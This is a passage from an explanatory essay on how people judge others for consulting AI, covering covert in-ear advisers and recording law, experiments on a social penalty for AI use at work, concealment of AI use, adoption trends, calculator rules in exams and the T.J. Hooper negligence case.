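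Nilgar and colleagues do not report how many players noticed or felt cheated, so we cannot tell how common either reaction is. Because a researcher operated the robot, it avoided errors that a real adviser would make. A competitive game may also provoke more resentment than an ordinary chat. Still, the wearers were comfortable with an arrangement that at least one opponent strongly resented, and they would not have learned of that resentment from their own experience.

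People may object to an adviser that helps one side during a conversation, even if it records nothing. Suppose Ana's adviser keeps no transcript but whispers replies to her while she and Ben negotiate over his leaving date. Ben might guard his words if he knew software was analysing them for weaknesses. He might also want an adviser of his own.

A reasonable reply is that people have always sought advice about difficult conversations. Job candidates rehearse their answers, and a negotiator can call a lawyer during a break. An in-ear adviser differs mainly in its timing. It responds to what Ben has just said, and he has no sign that Ana is consulting anyone. If both had advisers and knew it, the negotiation would be fair again.

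That solution would not work on a date. If Ana remembers that Ben's sister is ill, he will probably take it as a sign that she listened and cared. If her earpiece reminded her, he may feel deceived, even though he has lost nothing. Giving him an earpiece too would make it worse. As with the phone calls that Uhde and Hassenzahl discuss, acceptance depends largely on what the conversation is for.

### What consent to recording covers

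Laws on recording conversations protect Ben in some places, but mostly against a different harm. The US federal Wiretap Act generally lets people secretly record conversations they take part in, unless they do so to commit a crime or another legal wrong. About a dozen states, including California and Pennsylvania, generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent to the recording. The Pennsylvania court that ruled against caller ID relied on the same principle. In Germany, secretly recording someone's private speech can be a crime.

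An always-on recorder fits badly with any of these rules. Where everyone must consent, Ana would have to ask each person she spoke to, from her doctor to a neighbour on the stairs. Where one person's consent is enough, hers covers only the conversations she takes part in, not a private discussion that her pendant picks up from the next room.

None of these rules requires Ana to reveal that she is getting advice. In most American states her own consent is enough, so Ben need not know about the device. Where he must consent to recording, he might agree because he wants accurate notes, without realizing that the same software is coaching her. Some laws cover listening through a device as well as recording, so an adviser that deletes the sound immediately may still be covered. But an adviser can work without the other person's voice. The researchers in the card game did not record what players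 said to each other while they played, and one player still felt cheated.

Some institutions do ban secret help. Chess players may not consult a computer during a tournament, and students may not wear an earpiece in an exam. These rules work because everyone agrees on what the participants should do unaided, but people have no such agreement about ordinary conversation, such as talking over lunch.

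### When a hint should stay private

Requiring people to announce every adviser would be hard on those who need one. Someone with memory loss might want a whispered reminder of a visitor's name, which could be useless if she had to explain it first. People with poor hearing also have reason to want help that doesn't draw attention to them. Techsponential reports that Meta announced a paid hearing-assistance feature for its glasses in September 2026. One participant in the card game suggested that nurses could use private hints to recall details about their patients.

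American law already allows some help of this kind. The federal wiretap law does not count a hearing aid as an interception device if it corrects someone's hearing "to not better than normal". The principle is attractive because such a hearing aid gives its wearer no advantage over others in the room. It is harder to apply to memory, because a device that stores every conversation can give its owner a better memory than anyone has naturally. Reminding a person with dementia of a name restores an ability they have lost, but a salesman could use the same feature to charm 200 customers he has barely met.

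Nilgar and colleagues suggest that in some settings people may only need to know that a private channel exists or what its general purpose is, while other settings may call for their consent. A woman with memory loss could tell her friends once that her earpiece helps her with names, then keep each reminder to herself. Telling a stranger even that much would reveal her condition, so she would have to choose between explaining it and letting him think she remembered him.

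## How are people judged for consulting AI?

Colleagues who learn that someone asked a chatbot for advice may think less of them, even if the person asked at a desk and exposed no one else to a microphone. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) named this effect and reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. People who used AI at work expected others to rate them lower for it, and others did rate them lower.

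### The same help from a colleague

Jessica Reif began studying how people are judged for using AI after employees at several organizations told her they hesitated to use it because of how it would look, even when they had no complaint about its output. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the first experiment she and her co-authors ran, in which 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone what they had used.

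In the second experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who got help from AI, help from a colleague or no help at all. They rated the AI users as lazier than the other two groups, and as less competent, less diligent and less independent. The researchers varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 descriptions and found a penalty regardless of all three. The comparison with a colleague's help is the most informative because it shows that people were not just marking employees down for needing help.

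People risk nothing by calling a stranger lazy on a questionnaire, so the third experiment involved money. First, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others acted as managers and chose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on the chosen candidate's performance. Managers who did not use AI tended to hire people who did not use it either, while those who used it often were more likely to prefer a daily user.

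In the fourth experiment, 1,006 participants assessed candidates for a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalized emails. Participants who did not use AI tended to think that AI users were lazy and therefore a poor fit, especially for the manual task. Using AI for other work is unlikely to make someone worse at writing by hand, so these participants were apparently judging the candidate's character. For the digital task, the penalty disappeared, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to the job than people who used traditional office software.

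### Fifty blurred pictures

These experiments show what people think of AI users, but not whether people whose jobs are at stake use AI less as a result. To test this, Almog (2026, *Barriers to AI Adoption*) hired 450 American freelancers in July 2025 through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, and paid them $10 each to categorize pictures. He offered about 30 per cent of them a second job at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources (HR) specialist.

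Each worker classified 50 blurred images using 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck. An AI system then gave its own answer. If the two answers differed, the worker could only keep the first answer or switch to the AI's. The workers knew that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time. Their own first answers were right only 55 per cent of the time on average, and no worker alone was more accurate than the AI.

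Almog divided the workers into three groups, which differed only in what the specialist would see and know. For the first group, the specialist would see only how many final answers were correct. For the second, the specialist would also see how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. The specialist would see the same information about the third group, but Almog told these workers he had assured the specialist that every candidate had a strong record on Upwork. All 450 workers knew that the specialist was instructed to predict who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI help, so they had no obvious reason to avoid the AI's answers.

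Workers switched their answers less often when their reliance on the AI was visible, on 26.2 per cent of images compared with 30.5 per cent when it was private. On images where they disagreed with the AI, switching fell from 64 to 56 per cent. Final accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. A typical worker made about two fewer switches and one more mistake in 50 images. Even the workers with privacy would have been more accurate, on average, if they had accepted every answer the AI gave.

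Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate. They also did not get better at spotting the AI's errors. In effect, they turned down good advice at random. When Almog randomly cancelled 14 per cent of the switches in the private group's results, that group's average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points gained by the workers whose reliance was visible.

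Almog's model shows why this could still make sense for someone who wants a high score. Let p be the worker's confidence in the first answer and κ (kappa) the probability that the AI is right. If only accuracy counts, the worker should switch whenever p is below κ. If the evaluator also takes off points for switching, the worker should switch only when

p < κ − λ,

where λ (lambda) is the penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers. Suppose κ is 0.85 and λ is 0.36. The worker should then ignore the AI unless less than 49 per cent sure of the first answer. Someone who is 60 per cent sure would keep an answer with a 40 per cent chance of being wrong and turn down one with a 15 per cent chance.

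Almog asked 93 of the workers he rehired to score 20 profiles of other returning workers, each showing the worker's accuracy and reliance on the AI. A higher score made a worker more likely to become the evaluator's partner in the second job, and evaluators earned more if their partner did well. One extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about one point, while one extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Adopting three more of the AI's answers therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than making one more mistake. Of the 70 evaluators whose scores showed a statistically significant response to reliance, 69 penalized it, although all of them had recently done the job under the same scrutiny.

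This makes pluralistic ignorance an unlikely explanation. Unlike the Saudi husbands in Bursztyn's study, Almog's workers expected a penalty and then imposed it on others, so accurate information about their peers would probably have confirmed their fears. However, the HR specialist may have been more lenient than the workers.

Workers who were told that the specialist already thought well of them relied on the AI as little as workers who weren't told this, and their accuracy was just as low. Many said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

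To find out what workers were afraid of, Almog let them choose whether the public feedback on their Upwork profiles would describe them as hard-working, highly skilled or confident in their own judgment. In the private group, 57 per cent chose effort, 31 per cent skill and 12 per cent confidence. Almog told the other workers that the feedback would also show whether they had relied on AI more than average, and that this might worry future employers. Among them, 26 per cent chose confidence and 49 per cent effort. The warning may have increased their concern, but nothing in it indicated which quality they should defend.

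The workers seem to have feared that relying heavily on the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgment. Reif's participants had laziness in mind instead. The difference may be due to how the task worked. Every worker had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, so switching to it could not save them the effort of looking at the picture.

### Identical code, different authors

People can be judged less competent for using AI even when their work is just as good. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025, *Research*) showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code. Those who believed another engineer had written it with AI rated that engineer's competence 9 per cent lower than did those who believed the engineer had written it without AI.

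Çıtak's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025) gives the ratings behind this figure. On an 11-point scale, average competence ratings fell from 6.80 to 6.18, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider fairly small. Ratings of the work barely differed, at 7.02 and 6.90. LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) wrongly reports that engineers rated the code 9 per cent worse. This error changes the meaning of the result, because the reviewers accepted that the code was good but gave its author less credit for it.

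The penalty for using AI was twice as large for women as for men, 0.83 points compared with 0.41. Male engineers who had not adopted AI were the harshest, rating women who used it 1.79 points lower than women who did not. Engineers who had adopted AI imposed no significant penalty.

Reif and her co-authors found no difference between men and women, but other research suggests one can appear. Fortune (2026) describes a test by a researcher named Chatoo, in which people judged the same AI-assisted CV under a man's name or a woman's. They were twice as likely to doubt the woman's competence. One reader was not sure "Emily" had the skills for the job, while another thought "James" had "just needed a bit of help". Observers may be more likely to see AI use as a sign of incompetence in fields such as engineering, where they already doubt women's ability. Reif's descriptions covered many occupations,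 which could have hidden such an effect.

Some engineers apparently avoid AI because they expect their managers to think less of their coding ability for using it. Çıtak describes a survey of 919 engineers about this expected penalty. Among those who expected almost no penalty, 61 per cent had adopted AI, compared with 33 per cent of those who expected a large one. The link remained after the researchers allowed for how hard engineers thought the tool was to learn and how much they enjoyed coding. But engineers who dislike AI for some other reason may also assume that their managers dislike it. The average expected penalty was below 2 on a 7-point scale for both women and men, so fear of the manager can explain only part of the low adoption.

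### What doctors think of other doctors

The largest penalty was among clinicians. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians from the Johns Hopkins hospitals each read about a physician choosing a drug for a patient with diabetes. The physician used no AI, used AI to verify a decision, or used AI as the main tool for making it.

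| Physician's use of AI | Clinical skill (out of 7) | Competence (out of 7) | Healthcare experience (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Using AI as the main tool lowered the rating for clinical skill by about 1.5 standard deviations, nearly five times the effect among engineers. Using it to verify a decision lowered the rating by about 0.6 standard deviations.

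The clinicians had more reason than the engineers to worry about the physician's methods, because the engineers could read the code and see that it was good. The clinicians rated generative AI's usefulness for accurate assessment at 4.30 out of 7, just above the midpoint, so they could reasonably doubt a doctor who relied mainly on it. The survey dates from August and September 2024, when AI models were much weaker than they are now. It went to about 4,000 clinicians, and those who chose to complete it may have had unusually strong views.

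Members of the public also penalize doctors for using AI. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people assessed advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. Younger participants reacted more strongly than older ones.

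### The cost of owning up

An employee who expects a penalty for using AI can keep quiet about it, but may be found out. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants trusted people who disclosed their use of AI less than people who did not mention it. They trusted people even less when a third party revealed their use of AI.

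Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is behaving properly in a given setting. People still expect human effort in writing, thinking and creative work, and a disclosure draws attention to the use of AI instead. In the experiments, reported in *The transparency dilemma*, people lost trust however the disclosure was worded and whether it was voluntary or compulsory.

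Someone who cares only about being trusted does better to hide their AI use if the chance of exposure is below d/e, where d is the trust lost by disclosing and e is the larger amount lost through exposure. If disclosure loses 10 points of trust and exposure loses 25, hiding it is better when the chance of exposure is below 40 per cent. An employer who requires disclosure but cannot detect AI use will therefore mostly penalize honest employees. Schilke and Reimann recommend that employers back compulsory disclosure with AI detectors, but this would help only if the detectors were accurate.

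### Love letters and computer code

How people are judged also depends on what they use AI for. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarizes six preregistered studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett with 3,935 British participants. Participants were much more critical of people who used AI for love letters, apologies and wedding vows than of people who used it to write code or plan a schedule. They saw someone who used AI for a personal message as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when that person had finished the message personally, given good reasons for using AI and been honest about it.

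People value an apology partly for the effort behind it. If a husband spends an evening finding the right words, his wife learns something about him that she would not learn from the words alone. She would learn much less if he spent the evening debugging a spreadsheet, and she would not mind if he finished early. People usually consult AI to save time and effort, but this is a drawback when the effort is part of the message.

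*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) supports a milder version of this argument. When participants considered why someone might have used AI to write a message, their most common explanation was that the sender needed help finding the right words. This was mentioned 73 times, compared with 11 for laziness and nine for a lack of regard for the recipient. One participant thought the sender, John, probably "couldn't figure out the right words to use". On this account, an apology John wrote with AI is weaker evidence of warmth than one he wrote without it, but it does not prove that he is cold. The same reasoning implies that using AI could make an unpleasant message reflect less badly on its sender, since the recipient could not be sure that the sender had chosen the harshest words.

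### Why asking a colleague is different

People also worry about looking incompetent when they ask another person for advice, but this fear is often mistaken. In *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice*, Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer (2015) found that people rated those who asked for advice as more competent than those who did not. The benefit was greatest when the task was hard, when the adviser was an expert and when the rater was the person consulted. But Yang and colleagues cite work in which seeking advice made people seem less competent even when the advice improved their decisions.

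One reason for the benefit is flattery. When a junior colleague asks a manager for advice, the manager may take that choice as a sign of good judgment. The manager gets no such compliment if the colleague asks a chatbot. But flattery cannot fully explain why people prefer those who consult humans. Reif's participants read about strangers who had consulted other strangers, and they still rated employees who had help from a colleague above those who had help from AI.

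Choosing whom to ask also takes some knowledge of who is good at what, and a busy expert may refuse to answer a lazy question. A chatbot will answer almost any question from almost anyone, so consulting one reveals less about the person asking.

Studies of advice from people and studies of advice from AI also tend to measure different things. Rowsey (2022), in *Seeking Advice in the Workplace*, examined asking for advice separately from how much of it people take. Everyone in Almog's experiment received the AI's answers automatically, so the evaluators judged only how often workers followed them. An employee who asked a colleague about 50 pictures and changed her mind on 15 might not look very confident either. Reif's second experiment compared AI and human advisers directly, so it is better evidence of a difference between them.

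One social advantage of consulting AI is that it can stay private. In six studies with 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people feared negative evaluation less after receiving social support from AI than from a human. An employee who asks a lawyer down the corridor to explain a contract reveals that she doesn't understand it, but the lawyer may respect her for asking. If she asks a chatbot, nobody needs to know, but she gets no credit for asking, and if her colleagues find out, she may lose some of their respect.

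### Is the penalty a fair inference?

Observers who rate AI users lower are not necessarily prejudiced. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, an earlier poster by Reif, Larrick and Soll, points out that AI reduces the effort and ability needed for a good result, so the result is weaker evidence of either.

Suppose that half of a company's engineers are strong and half are weak. Without AI, 80 per cent of the strong engineers and 20 per cent of the weak ones could write a certain program. With AI, 90 per cent and 70 per cent could. A reviewer who sees the finished program and knows that its author worked alone should put the chance that the author is strong at

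0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80 per cent.

If the author used AI, the chance is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56 per cent.

The reviewer can therefore rate the second author lower for identical code without being biased against AI. Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, told LeadDev that the engineers' ratings were not "unreasonable", because someone who used AI is more likely to have missed basic problems in the code. The program is still evidence in the second author's favour, because the reviewer should have put the chance at 50 per cent before seeing it.

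This defence does not cover all the findings. AI makes coding easier for men too, so the defence cannot justify a penalty twice as large for women. It also does not fit Almog's evaluators very well. Their partners would have the same AI help in the second job, so unaided skill mattered much less than using the AI well. The AI's answers had made every worker more accurate, and most would have gained more by following them more often.

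Evidence on whether AI users have weaker skills is mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz. In trials with 1,222 people, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for solutions may have been less motivated from the start.

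*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for writing. People who practised with an AI tool made less effort than people who practised without one, but their writing skill improved more. Most young adults surveyed for the same paper thought that using AI makes people lazier and less capable. In this experiment, they were roughly right about effort but wrong about skill. It is therefore hard to judge a colleague's ability from the fact that she used AI without knowing how she used it.

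Some people penalise AI users as well as drawing conclusions about their skill. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could give up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had used AI for a task. They destroyed 36 per cent of the earnings of those who had relied on it completely. A cautious hiring decision can protect an employer from a bad employee, but these participants gained no such protection, so their behaviour looks more like the enforcement of a social norm. Office workers can rarely reduce a colleague's wages, but they can withhold favours. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* finds that coworkers form negative judgments of colleagues who work with AI and help them less.

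### Where the penalty disappears

Most of the 2026 research still finds a penalty for using AI, but its size depends on who is judging and where. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that people judging identical work were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend AI users for prominent projects. But in companies that celebrated AI use, the perception that AI users were lazy almost disappeared, and people rated them as more efficient than colleagues who disclosed no AI use. Atlassian sells workplace software, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Companies that celebrate AI may also attract employees who already like it.

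The finding that AI users judge other people's AI use less harshly has the same problem. Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* states that the penalty in Reif's research disappeared when the evaluators used AI frequently, and Acar's adopters did not penalize AI use either. But no one assigned these people to use AI, and they may have started because they already thought well of it. If so, giving AI to a sceptical manager would not necessarily change the manager's mind.

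Schilke and Reimann's results are a further reason for doubt. They report in EGADE's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?* that evaluators with positive attitudes to technology reacted less strongly to disclosure, but frequent use of AI made no difference. They call this "interpersonal hypocrisy" because people criticize others for something they do themselves. The two sets of findings may be compatible, because an evaluator who uses AI every day might consider another user competent but still trust her less after she discloses her use.

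How the AI behaves may also matter. In *The New Social Image* (2026), a small experiment on AI at work, participants had more positive and fewer negative feelings when the AI was less proactive, and the difference was larger when the AI was competent. One possible reason is that good, unrequested advice leaves people with less to contribute, which would be a problem for makers of always-on advisers. But the result concerns participants' own feelings, not whether colleagues would respect them less.

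Colleagues also react to what someone achieves with AI. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that knowing who uses AI becomes less informative as the tools become standard. It found that people responded differently to a coworker's AI-assisted performance depending on how closely their own work was tied to that coworker's. For example, colleagues may welcome a teammate's faster reports if they all share the benefit, but be less pleased if the reports make them look slow.

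It is hard to know how far these results extend. Almog's workers were all in the United States, Yang's clinicians worked for one American health system, and Reif's participants came from online samples. The British studies and Acar's research at a global technology company suggest that the penalty also exists outside the United States, but the studies used different tasks and questions, so they cannot show whether the penalty is larger in one country than in another.

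Most raters also knew almost nothing else about the person they were judging. In a description a few lines long, a sentence about AI is a large part of the evidence. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for someone with a long reputation for hard work. Almog tried to imitate that kind of familiarity by offering reassurance about workers' records. This failed, but a message vouching for 450 strangers gives people much less to go on than working with someone for ten years.

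## When does consulting AI become normal, or even expected?

Most experiments from 2024 to 2026 found that people think less of colleagues who consult AI, but this may not last. Disapproval could fade as more people use AI, much as objections to telephoned dinner invitations did. People could instead settle on different rules for different occasions, accepting a chatbot's help with a spreadsheet but not with wedding vows. Or they could come to expect one another to consult AI, and think less of an accountant who doesn't.

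Each of these courses would leave different traces in the data.

| Course | How people rate the same piece of work | What people hide |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval fades | The penalty for using AI shrinks for every kind of task, even among raters who don't use AI | Very little |
| Rules differ by occasion | The penalty disappears for some tasks and persists for others, and raters agree on which | AI use where it is unwelcome |
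| Consulting becomes expected | People who worked without AI get lower ratings | That they did not use AI |

All three could happen at once in different occupations. The best way to test whether attitudes are softening would be to repeat one experiment unchanged for several years. Existing studies used different tasks and raters, so a smaller penalty in a later study would not prove that attitudes had changed.

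### From trying AI to relying on it

AI use at work is growing. In August 2025, 45 per cent of American employees used it at least a few times a year and 23 per cent at least a few times a week, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. A year later these figures were 53 and 32 per cent, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share who used AI only occasionally barely changed, so the growth was in regular use.

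*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) found the same pattern in a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 US employees, surveyed between 2023 and early 2026, many of them more than once. The share who used AI frequently, meaning at least a few times a week, rose from 9.7 to 27.4 per cent. Occasional use doubled to about 20 per cent by mid-2025 and then levelled off. After 2024, most of the growth came from occasional users becoming frequent ones.

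Rapid growth in AI use need not end with everyone using it, because some users stop or nearly stop. Between one survey and the next, 28 per cent of occasional users became frequent users, but 17.5 per cent went back to using AI once a year or less, as did 7 per cent of frequent users. About a quarter of non-users started. If these rates stayed the same, the workforce would eventually settle at about 43 per cent frequent users, 26 per cent occasional users and 31 per cent who hardly ever used AI. This is not a forecast, because the time between surveys varied and the rates have been changing.

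Managers seem to strongly influence whether using AI becomes normal at work. Makridis found that, after adjusting for demographic differences, employees who thought their organization had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently. Employees who had recently received meaningful feedback were more likely to see a clear strategy, which suggests that they learned what was acceptable from their managers' everyday behaviour as well as from official policy. Frequent users who saw no clear strategy reported more burnout than non-users did.

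Gallup also reports that employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. Only 36 per cent of employees in organizations that had introduced AI strongly agreed that their manager did. These findings mostly compare people in different situations, so they cannot show how much a manager's encouragement would change an employee's behaviour. People who use AI every day are also more likely to have noticed that their company has a plan for it.

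An experiment in *Would I regret being different?* (2025) gives more direct evidence that other people's behaviour matters. Participants read about an employee who was unsure how to tackle a project and looked around the office to see how others worked. In some versions, the employee's manager or colleagues usually asked an AI tool for advice, and in others they asked a senior analyst. Aversion to choosing AI weakened when AI was the usual choice. The scenario was hypothetical, but the result fits Bicchieri's view that people's choices depend partly on what they believe others do.

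More Americans are using AI, but many are wary of it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, though the question's wording had changed slightly. It also found that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults but were also more likely to expect it to harm society. These are opinions about AI in general, and someone who worries about its effect on society may not mind that a colleague asked it about a contract. Still, they give reason to doubt that approval automatically follows use.

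### Sixty per cent of us, ninety per cent of them

If disapproval were fading, people would have less reason to hide their AI use. In a survey by the software company WalkMe, 48.8 per cent of American employees admitted hiding their use to avoid judgment, as did 53.4 per cent of top executives (Fortune, 2025). In spring 2026, by contrast, Atlassian found that nearly 80 per cent of knowledge workers were open about it with managers and peers.

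The two companies asked different people different questions, so their results do not show that concealment fell sharply within a year. People who keep quiet about using AI are also not always trying to hide it. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports a survey by another company, Slingshot, in which 45 per cent of employees kept their AI use quiet. The youngest workers worried about being judged, but older ones mostly saw no need to mention it.

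Company surveys like these are better for suggesting questions than for measuring a trend. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a larger university study, covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. It found that 57 per cent had avoided revealing their AI use or had not been transparent about it, according to HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work*. But this figure doesn't separate people who feared disapproval from people who never mentioned it.

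Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas tried to measure how much people under-report their AI use. In early 2025 they asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own use and then about other students'. About 60 per cent said they used AI themselves, while 90 per cent said the average student did, according to The Hechinger Report. The method relies on people being more willing to admit something about their friends than about themselves.

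The researchers then asked 98 other undergraduates to explain the gap. Most pointed to shame and a fear of seeming unable to do the work. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas estimates that the true figure is close to 90 per cent, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on students' laptops when he walks to the back of his classroom.

If 90 per cent of students used AI, a third of the users must have denied it, and if 75 per cent did, a fifth must have. If the true figure was 60 per cent, nobody lied and students overestimated how many others used AI. One student in the second survey favoured the last explanation, and research on student drinking has found similar overestimates.

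The wording of the question could also explain the difference. If 60 per cent of students use AI, then the average student uses it, and 90 per cent could correctly say so without anyone lying or misjudging their peers. But the wording would not easily explain the answers about frequency. Students typically thought their peers used AI four or five days a week, while the most common answer about their own use was zero to one day.

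### Why secrecy keeps people guessing

Pluralistic ignorance lasts longer when people hide their use of AI, because they usually also hide that they approve of it. Suppose the share of an office's employees who use AI rises from 30 to 50 per cent, while the share of users who admit it falls from 80 to 40 per cent. Visible use then falls from 24 to 20 per cent of employees. Their colleagues would think AI was becoming less popular and would mistake silent users for people who objected to it.

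Secrecy can also give people a poor impression of what AI users produce. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026), workers saw the ability to remove signs of AI from their work as proof of expertise. If skilled users remove the signs and careless ones leave them in, colleagues will mostly recognize AI in bad work. They will also have fewer chances to learn from the skilled users, a problem the paper emphasizes.

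The Chicago students, by contrast, believed that nearly everyone used AI, yet many were apparently ashamed to admit using it. To stop feeling ashamed, they would also have to believe that other students and professors approved, and professors were giving them contradictory messages. Openness would not necessarily help where the disapproval is real, as it was among Almog's freelancers.

### How calculators got their own examination papers

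Imas expects shame about AI to fade among students, and compares AI to the calculator. He argues that students aren't ashamed of using calculators because they know where they are supposed to use them, and teachers design other parts of the course so that students can't use them.

American schools and examiners took decades to work out the rules for using calculators. Pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s, and in 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics recommended that pupils of all ages use them. The Advanced Placement calculus exam, which pupils take for university credit, allowed calculators in 1983 and 1984 but then barred them until 1993, when it began to require them. Later, some parts of the exam required a graphing calculator and others allowed no calculator.

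England made a similar division. Pupils taking the mathematics GCSE, usually at 16, sit one paper without a calculator and two with one. But the government removed calculators from the national tests for 11-year-olds in 2014, so the rules did not become steadily more permissive.

Some evidence supported treating pupils of different ages differently. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies and found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved pupils' pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine), where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils.

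Under rules like these, whether using a tool counts as cheating depends on the setting. Examiners expect pupils to use a calculator in the second GCSE paper, but using one in the first is cheating. Some university students seem to think about AI this way. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 students at British universities. Of those who used AI in their studies, 67 per cent said they would not use it in an assessment if told not to. Only 5.2 per cent of habitual users admitted that they usually or always ignored such a ban, though students have a reason to understate this.

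AI is harder to restrict than a calculator because it can do much more of the work. An examiner can let pupils use a calculator and still test whether they know which sum to do, whereas a chatbot can write a whole take-home essay. Imas used to assess students almost entirely on work they did at home, but he has dropped the policy papers and now holds midterm exams in class. Employers who want some work done without AI will find such a rule harder to enforce because offices have no equivalent of an exam hall.

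### Paying for something they would ban

People can also feel obliged to use AI without approving of it. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked American parents how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's education. The parents answered for four situations, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI. The answers had real consequences, because the researchers gave some parents the subscription and others money.

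Parents were willing to pay over 60 per cent more when 80 per cent of other teenagers used AI than when 20 per cent did. Some parents also read about an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to AI later did nearly 20 per cent worse on a test without it. Reading this made them more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills and raised the share who would prefer a world in which no students used AI from 44 to 57 per cent, but it did not reduce what they would pay.

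In follow-up experiments, parents did not think AI was any better, or a ban any less desirable, when more teenagers used it. They seem to have worried mainly that their own child would fall behind. They were much like the racing cyclists who needed air tyres because their rivals had them. Parents could feel this pressure without fearing disapproval, so it was not a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, but it could still make AI nearly unavoidable.

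Some employers already expect their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that using AI was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Molly Sands, who leads the research team at Atlassian, said that in her part of the technology industry, people who don't use AI are the ones who have to explain themselves.

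Imas points out that an expectation like this should reverse the bias in surveys, leading people to overstate their use. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026), a company survey, provides slight evidence of this. In it, 26 per cent of workers had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team, and the most common reason people gave for limiting their use was pride. Together with the surveys of concealment, this suggests that some employees hide their use of AI and others hide their refusal, depending on where they work.

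### Two tugs without a working radio

A court can impose a duty to use a technology before most people in a trade have adopted it. The best-known American example began in March 1928, when the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three barges of coal from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey after its crew was rescued.

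The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts by radio every morning and evening. Four other tows had sheltered at the breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast. The evening forecast was worse, predicting that winds would become "fresh to strong". The masters of the *Montrose* and *Hooper* did not hear it because the radios on board, which were their own, were not working. The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

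The owner argued that tug companies did not generally provide radios. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the appeals court, rejected this defence (*The T.J. Hooper*, 1932). He accepted that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He reasoned that common practice in a trade is usually reasonable, but that the trade cannot set its own legal standard. The court therefore held the tugs liable.

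Hand later put the idea into a formula in another case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < PL,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the loss if the accident happens. Suppose that consulting an AI system takes $10 worth of a doctor's time and prevents a $50,000 error in one patient out of 2,000. The expected saving is $25 per patient, so it would be careless not to consult it. But if the system's false alarms also lead to unnecessary tests costing an average of $20 per patient, the burden rises to $30 and the doctor is right to do without it.

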